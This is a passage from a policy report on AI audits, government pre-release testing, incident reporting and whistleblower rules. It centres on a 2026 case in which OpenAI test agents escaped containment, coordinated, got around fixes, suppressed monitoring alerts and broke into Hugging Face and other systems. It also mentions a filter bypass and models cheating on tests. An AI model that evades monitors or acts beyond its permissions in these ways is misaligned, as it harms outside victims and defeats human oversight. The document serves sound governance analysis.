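Inspections by government staff can work too. California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected businesses, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

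More inspections do not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another trial in Gujarat, run by the same team as the audit experiment, in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but they found no more of the extreme polluters, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was already using its judgment to visit the plants it suspected most, so the extra visits mainly turned up smaller offenses. An AI law judged by the number of audits it produced could likewise look successful without reducing risk.

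### The new AI auditors

The main AI arrangements resemble Gujarat's old system more than its reform.

| Arrangement | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Can anyone recheck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random draw | Central pool | Yes, a second team measures again |
| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | No provision |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State officials can read the reports |
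| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | The state can discipline auditors |
| The Code | The signatory | Presumably the signatory | The AI Office can run its own tests |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which grants the access | METR's funders | Readers, as far as redactions allow |

Judging by what has been made public, an Accord signatory can choose the most lenient auditor available and replace it after a harsh report. Having the auditor report to a board committee may help, but the board answers to the same shareholders as management.

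California has begun to set rules for auditors. SB 813 creates a commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum set for compliance with state law and an advanced set for systems that go well beyond it. Auditors with enough expertise to judge whether systems meet the advanced standards can qualify as "independent verification organizations." As the bill stood in July 2026, the commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. AB 1405 adds a state registry of auditors and standards for their independence. Gavin Newsom has signed both laws and ordered agencies to put them into effect quickly, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

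The two laws regulate auditors, but they don't appear to require any frontier developer to hire one. A report that Newsom released on November 18, 2026, recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training and use. If California adopts this recommendation, it will already have a registry and disciplinary rules, which raise *s* and *F* in the formula above. But *r* would stay high if developers could pick their auditors.

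The Code requires independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the signatory has already assessed and found acceptable. This saves effort on minor updates, but the signatory makes the comparison itself and might miss new dangers. The second applies if the signatory has searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

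The exception for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it also rewards a company that sets its requirements for evaluators too high or offers them too little access. The AI Office could limit this by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and checking a signatory's claim that none was available. It can also recheck an evaluator's work by testing the model itself, whereas Gujarat's regulator had no way to recheck its auditors' work before the reform.

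Anthropic has proposed changes that would bring AI evaluation closer to the Gujarat model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it proposes that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer, and that governments fund them directly or arrange a common pool. Evaluators would also be generally free to publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. Anthropic doesn't propose taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, so a developer could still avoid a critical one.

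Gujarat's pollution audits would be difficult to copy completely for AI. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument measures whether a model is misaligned. There are also few qualified evaluators to assign at random, and a poorly qualified auditor would find little even with perfect incentives. Regulators could start with the AI claims that are easier to recheck. A second team could repeat an attack on a filter, measure how much agent activity a monitoring system covers, or confirm that the company ran a promised test.

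### What US pre-release access has achieved

The US government has two ways to examine or restrict a frontier model. One is the voluntary vetting that began with the June 2026 executive order, in which companies let the government examine their models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders don't know what counts as a bad result or what happens after one.

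On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are compulsory limits on the technology that foreigners can obtain, to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their launch. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this combination of controls and requests as licensing in practice. That seems right, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse a request.

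The withdrawal of Fable 5 is poor evidence that government testing finds risk. Amazon's researchers, not the government, found the bypass that prompted it, and the model was already public by then. Taking the model offline removed little danger because much weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic could probably have trained its new classifier while the model stayed online.

No published finding explains the limits on GPT-5.6 either. The government may have found something serious and kept it secret, which is sometimes the right thing to do, or it may have wanted more time. As with Mythos Preview, a delay reduces risk only if defenders use the time.

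The best public evidence for government testing is still CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The testing found specific flaws and led to a fix within a day. The arrangement was voluntary, and CAISI had no power to block a release. So the government can find things that developers miss, but there is no public evidence that the newer, more forceful system has done so.

### Secrecy, capacity and political use

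Developers object that outside checks expose secrets. This is a fair concern because an evaluator who sees unreleased models and training methods becomes a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the developer's premises and equipment. Six METR employees now do this at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

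Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. Its reason is not only commercial, since faster progress everywhere could itself raise risk, but readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Redactions were a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report says otherwise, METR left out nothing important to its conclusions.

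Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra has helped carry out METR's investigations, so the standard would apply to her own work. She also thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. On that view, an outsider does more good by running new experiments than by checking a company's statements. This argument applies less to simple compliance questions, such as whether a company kept its logs.

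The objection about capacity is harder to answer. California business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said auditors lacked common standards. The Chamber later added that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for every industry that uses AI. A law limited to frontier models would help, because its commission would need far fewer kinds of expertise. The supply of auditors should also grow once a law creates steady demand, and Illinois has allowed until 2028 for this. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

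Even with more money, it will take time to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

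METR's public criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that it goes easy on its friends. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. That definition doesn't address friendship, and a company that can revoke an evaluator's access has some influence even if it never threatens to do so. A law guaranteeing access would fix this more reliably than a stricter definition.

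A safety-testing law can do harm if officials use the tests to reward allies or punish critics. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed no published standard, so whatever the motive, outsiders could not tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way. Newsom's proposal that California should be able to order an emergency shutdown raises the same concern. The usual protections are published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. A government can provide all three while keeping the details of a dangerous flaw secret.

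Letting developers decide who can test their models is arbitrary in a different way. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but AISI had no right to test the model, and nobody could require the company to explain why it didn't give AISI access.

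## Does incident reporting help prevent the next incident?

An incident report helps prevent the next incident only if someone learns from it and fixes the cause. The biggest test of incident reporting so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The disclosures that followed exposed serious failures at OpenAI and probably led other organizations to check their own tests. The reporting laws contributed little, because companies voluntarily disclosed most of what mattered and outsiders found some of the rest.

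### What developers must report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three state laws came later, and all use the same definition of a reportable incident.

A developer covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Signatories of the Code report to the EU's AI Office, and their deadlines depend on the kind of harm.

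| Event | California SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 15 days, if it results from stolen or altered weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only as part of a catastrophe | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Only if someone dies or is injured, or as part of a catastrophe | 5 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Only for some injuries, or as part of a catastrophe | 15 days |
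| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No separate deadline |
| Near miss that harms nobody | Only if it meets the deception test | No clear deadline |

California's reporting rules and the EU AI Act mostly leave out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of California's four incident categories require actual harm. The AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

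California also requires very little information. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Code's requirement for a root cause analysis is much more useful, because a regulator can't tell from a date and a summary whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

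SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act does, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained.

### The warnings before the break-in

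OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
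| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a cyber test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
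| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack, and it informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The main failure was in escalation. Some OpenAI staff knew in May that agents were getting around their restrictions, and others saw related behavior in June. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand that agents were working together, or why this mattered. They approved fixes that the agents got around by July 8.

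Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's first public account described the break-in but not the warnings in May and June. Executives and researchers pressed the company for more, and Hugging Face published its own 23-page report in late July. OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings in full 36 days after its first announcement, the same day that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behavior.

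The August report was far more useful for prevention than the July announcement that a model had escaped. It revealed that staff had noticed the problem about six weeks before the break-in and that nobody with enough authority had acted. A law that required only a prompt, short notice would not have covered these details.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes new rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, but the system had not been running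 on these tests.

OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes anyway. The stronger case for disclosure is that it can warn people outside the company.

### Did the disclosure prompt other searches?

Anthropic searched its own cyber tests the same month. By July 31, a European Commission official had told reporters that both companies informed the EU of incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. AISI disclosed its own testing incident in August.

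The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. If so, the disclosure raised *d*, the chance of detecting a flaw, at another company, which is hard for any internal safeguard to do. Without such searches, an intrusion can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's January case did. It is much less clear whether the disclosure had a similar effect at Meta.

This is the best evidence that publicizing AI incidents can reduce risk, but it doesn't show that confidential filing does. If OpenAI had reported the incident only to an office in Sacramento, Anthropic would have had no new reason to search.

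### California's threshold and the lawsuit

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No one is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category covers models that deceive their developer.

Arnold and Llerena explain why this category is hard to apply. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but that may not count as using "deceptive techniques" against the company. The test was also designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for deliberate tests of deception probably didn't apply. The hardest element to prove is that the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might need a full investigation to show this, although reports are meant to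 start investigations.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own or their controls failed critically, even without injury or deception. The incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether that bill applied too, but it would have come much closer to covering the case.

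In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its change of mind is some evidence that the law was too narrow, but weak evidence that any particular amendment would work, since OpenAI was under heavy criticism and would also gain if its competitors had to meet similar standards.

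Other officials acted before any amendment. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which compels a company to provide information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, October 2).

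Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that the resulting danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public is a public nuisance under state law. He also alleges that the company made deceptive promises about safety and security. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

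OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI had specific warnings. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the May and June events in OpenAI's own report support him. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Neither claim depends on SB 53's reporting duty, so the state could investigate and sue even though OpenAI had no duty to report. But Bonta's lawsuit cites both OpenAI's later admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise, so a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less would be safer.

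### How the European Commission responded

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, though legal experts disagree about whether the law required it to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption for testing before release probably puts the event outside the reporting rules. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

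DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the event reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Sol's involvement seems to strengthen the case for reporting. If only the prototype had been involved, the exemption would have been much harder to dismiss, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been nearly the same.

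Two other incidents make OpenAI's record look worse. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed this on September 5 and that its leaders had known for weeks. Outside researchers also reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there.

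The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the wiki case either, but The Next Web cites a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as confirming that a report had arrived. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay."

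Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office judged voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

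According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its new formal powers if those fail. No order to correct or withdraw a model is public, so it is too early to say whether European reporting has led to a fix the companies would not have made anyway.

### What a wider duty would have changed

A wider duty would not have made OpenAI disclose the break-in much faster. On July 20 the company linked its agents to the attack, and it announced the link the next day. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified the source anyway. This means that *c* in the earlier formula, the chance of getting the same result without the duty, was high.

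A duty to report near misses could have helped by covering the earlier warnings. The table below shows when a report on each warning would have been due under three possible deadlines. The deadlines run from the day staff noticed the problem, and the late May warning is assumed to date from May 26.

| Warning | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: unauthorized internet access | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
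| June 27: security alert | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: compromised service | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |

The break-in began on July 11. Under California's 15-day deadline, only a report on the May warning would have been due before then. A 72-hour deadline would have required reports on all three warnings before the break-in, though the last would have left three days to act.

A timely report still might not have stopped the attack. SB 53's reporting rules give the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test, and its staff might not have recognized the danger from a short statement. Reporting would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, because deciding whether the June alert was reportable would have involved people beyond the on-call team, perhaps including someone who knew about the May activity. This is a guess, though Karnofsky found a similar benefit in writing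 a safety report.

The wiki and RubyGems cases are better arguments for a wider duty, since neither victim could investigate as well as Hugging Face could. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior and disclosed more cases. This is an improvement, but OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes.

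Even a broad reporting duty can't make a company report what it hasn't noticed. The Next Web reported that none of the monitoring in place caught the wiki activity. If reporting brings lawsuits and bad publicity, a duty that begins on discovery may also give companies a reason to monitor less. The remedy is to require a minimum level of monitoring as well, so that companies can't lawfully avoid reporting by not looking.

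The opposite danger is too many trivial reports. Models often try to cheat on difficult tests, and a regulator could learn little from thousands of reports of such attempts. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that would change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, such as unexpected behavior or a failed security control. A simpler trigger would be a model's unauthorized access to an outside network or system. That would have covered the May warning and Anthropic's intrusions, but not ordinary cheating inside a test.

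They also propose reducing the burden by letting companies send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account later, and combine less urgent events into periodic reports. Regulators would need the power to ask follow-up questions, for example about earlier warnings and how long the company took to respond. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies another gap in the EU's rules, which do not require an independent investigation. METR and Redwood were able to investigate the Hugging Face case because OpenAI let them.

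### What aviation and hospitals have learned

Aviation's best-known reporting system grew out of a warning that only one airline's pilots received. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

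The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting program. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove identifying details and send alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

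Denmark offers clearer evidence that protection affects reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg reported in 2003 that the country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. An increase this large is hard to attribute to chance, but the law also made reporting mandatory, so protection may not explain all of it.

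Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and warning systems also contributed, and no experiment has isolated the effect of incident reporting. Some reports have led to a corrected chart or procedure, but these cases don't show how many accidents reporting prevents.

Incident reporting systems can miss most harm, as a study of US hospitals found. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a separate review of patients' medical records. All the hospitals studied had reporting systems, but these captured only about 14% of the events in which care had harmed a patient.

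Of the 293 harmful events in the sample, staff had reported 40. Hospitals investigated 28 of those and changed a policy or practice after five, or fewer than 2% of the total. Some of the harm was not preventable, so the ideal share of events leading to changes would be well below 100%. But events dropped out at every stage, so collecting more reports would not have been enough. A 2025 follow-up found that hospitals still missed about half of such events.

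The missing reports were most often due to staff not thinking the event was reportable. AI developers are likely to have the same problem. An engineer who sees an agent reach a forbidden website may treat it as a minor bug, and defining reportable incidents in terms of "deception" and "catastrophic risk" makes that mistake easier.

| System | Protection for reporters | Who studies the reports | Who can require a fix |
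|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Anonymity and limited relief from penalties | Specialists at NASA | The FAA |
| US hospitals' internal systems | Varies | Hospital staff | Mainly hospital managers |
| California SB 53 | Exemption from public records law, but no immunity from lawsuits | The Office of Emergency Services | Nobody, under the reporting clause |
| The Code | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing | The AI Office | The AI Office |

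Aviation combines all three features, although it divides them between two agencies. The EU can require fixes, but The Next Web reported in August that the unit enforcing EU rules on frontier models had only 36 people. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of fault. California's reporting clause is weaker on all three features, though Newsom has proposed new powers for the state.

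Aviation's protections would need changes to suit AI because they mainly protect individual pilots, whereas the law makes AI companies responsible for reporting. Broad immunity could let companies escape liability by reporting incidents quickly. A better approach might protect prompt reports of near misses but not reports of incidents that harm outsiders. OpenAI could then have reported the May warning without much legal risk, while remaining liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

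### What regulators have published so far

California has published no summary of the incident reports it has received. Starting January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce one every year, with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Hugging Face case may not appear in the summary, since the state decided it did not meet the threshold. Because there are so few frontier developers, keeping them anonymous may also require the office to remove many useful details.

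The AI Office does not appear to have published a summary either. Most of what the public knows about the reports it receives comes from spokespeople's answers to journalists about particular cases. The Commission published a template for what companies should include in November 2025, and Regnier said that reports are "not just a tick-box". The AI Office could help other developers most by publishing the causes and fixes that companies report, with the companies' secrets removed.

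## Do internal risk roles and whistleblower protections matter?

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, but nobody with enough authority acted on them. Rules on risk roles are meant to ensure that such warnings reach someone with the authority to act. Whistleblower protections give employees another route when no such person exists or that person doesn't listen.

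There is little evidence that internal risk roles or whistleblower protections have prevented harm at an AI company. A few cases show what makes a safety role strong or weak. Studies of finance suggest that a risk role needs real power and that employees often uncover problems that official watchdogs miss.

### What the rules require

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. A signatory counts as complying if it assigns them roughly as follows.

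| Job | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product, and managers below them | Managing the risks from their own models and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or product, such as a chief risk officer | Helping and checking the owners, including through risk assessments |
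| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate |

Banks use much the same structure. It is meant to ensure that the people under pressure to launch a product are not the only ones judging whether it is ready. Smaller companies may use a simpler version, such as oversight by one board member instead of a committee.

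Commitment 8 also requires management to ensure that people in these jobs get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, though the Code sets no minimum for any of them. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Some of the signs the Code suggests are easy to produce, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff. Others are more informative, such as anonymous surveys showing that employees feel comfortable raising concerns, or evidence that the company acts on internal reports.

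In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a guide to these provisions. It concentrates on the four jobs, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for them. It interprets the provisions by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and sets priorities for carrying out each part. The legal principles it applies include proportionality, which should help keep companies from creating unnecessary committees. But a company could complete a checklist of roles without giving any of those roles power over a release.

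*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires less and does not specify an officer or committee. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its own processes. It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

The White House Accord calls for an internal team and a board committee but does not define the powers of either. Stan reports that the team is to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading every test result to writing a monthly memo. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the Accord suggests it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Lawmakers would first need to decide what the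 team may do when it finds a problem.

### When a role changes a decision

A risk officer is most likely to change a release decision if the officer can delay the release, reports to someone outside the product team, and has enough staff and computing power to find problems. Commitment 8 addresses the reporting line directly and the budget only loosely, and it does not give the risk officer a right to delay a release. The Code requires the company to judge the risks acceptable before release, but the executives responsible for the product could make that judgment over the risk officer's objection.

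Company frameworks differ widely on who decides. The Future of Life Institute compared the versions in force in late 2025 with the Code.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who oversees the decision | Audit in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Audits of the security program |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee that may reverse the decision | Independent security audits |
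| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold | The same councils | Only an example of a possible safeguard |
| Meta | An unspecified leadership team | No separate body clearly identified | None |
| xAI | Not defined | None identified | None |

OpenAI's internal oversight looks strong on paper because the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule management. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until particular safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so. A committee that has never used its power might still deter careless launches, but outsiders can't tell whether it does or simply approves everything.

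OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has had a visible effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, the group reviewed GPT-5's test results before the model's release in August 2025 and concluded that it had reached the High threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, that conclusion required sufficient safeguards before release. However, OpenAI had applied similar safeguards to ChatGPT agent a month earlier, so it might well have used them on GPT-5 without the group.

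Earlier cases at OpenAI are less encouraging, because two oversight bodies couldn't delay releases they didn't know about. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of GPT-4. Microsoft tested the model with users in India without the board's approval. It first denied this, then acknowledged it to The New York Times in 2024. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, has said that the company's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

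People in internal risk roles can also lose influence when they have too little time to do their work. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. If a company fixes the launch date before testing starts, its testers have little practical power to move it, even if they have formal authority to do so.

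The clearest example of a budget problem is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In July 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to this amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. The 20% figure at least let people see that the company had broken its promise, which would not be possible with the Code's standard of "appropriate" resources.

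Even the power to fire the chief executive may not be enough for a board to restrain a company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Any committee that tried to block an important product would face some of the same pressure, although this dispute was not over a single release.

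Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is a better template for a safety role. It came before wide internal use, so the reviewers didn't have to persuade anyone to stop a launch already under way. Mythos Preview passed, so the review did not test whether Anthropic would have accepted a bad result.

Roles lower in the company may matter just as much. OpenAI's new rules on who can stop or restart a run address the failure behind the Hugging Face break-in more directly than a new board committee would. A board that meets every few months can't handle an alert that needs an answer in 30 minutes. Commitment 8 requires clear responsibilities at all levels, including operational teams, so the AI Office could ask a signatory which staff can stop a dangerous test at night.

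### Who can report a danger, and to whom

Whistleblower protections help when the people in charge know about a danger and do nothing. California and the EU protect different people and different kinds of reports.

| | California SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, former staff and job applicants |
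| For what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Where | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The company's internal channel, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| Reward for the employee | None | None |

California's protection is strong for the employees it covers. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

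Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing see the reports and responses at least quarterly. This is one of the few duties in the statute that require regular reporting of bad news to the board. Under such a rule, OpenAI's board might have learned of the May warnings, although a quarterly report could have arrived too late.

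Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the protections of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee can go to the authorities without first using the company's channel. An employee who goes public is protected mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. In July 2025, the Code's drafters said in a statement published with the European Commission's text that existing protections were limited, and asked the AI Office to open its own channel with anonymous communication. The AI Office launched one that November.

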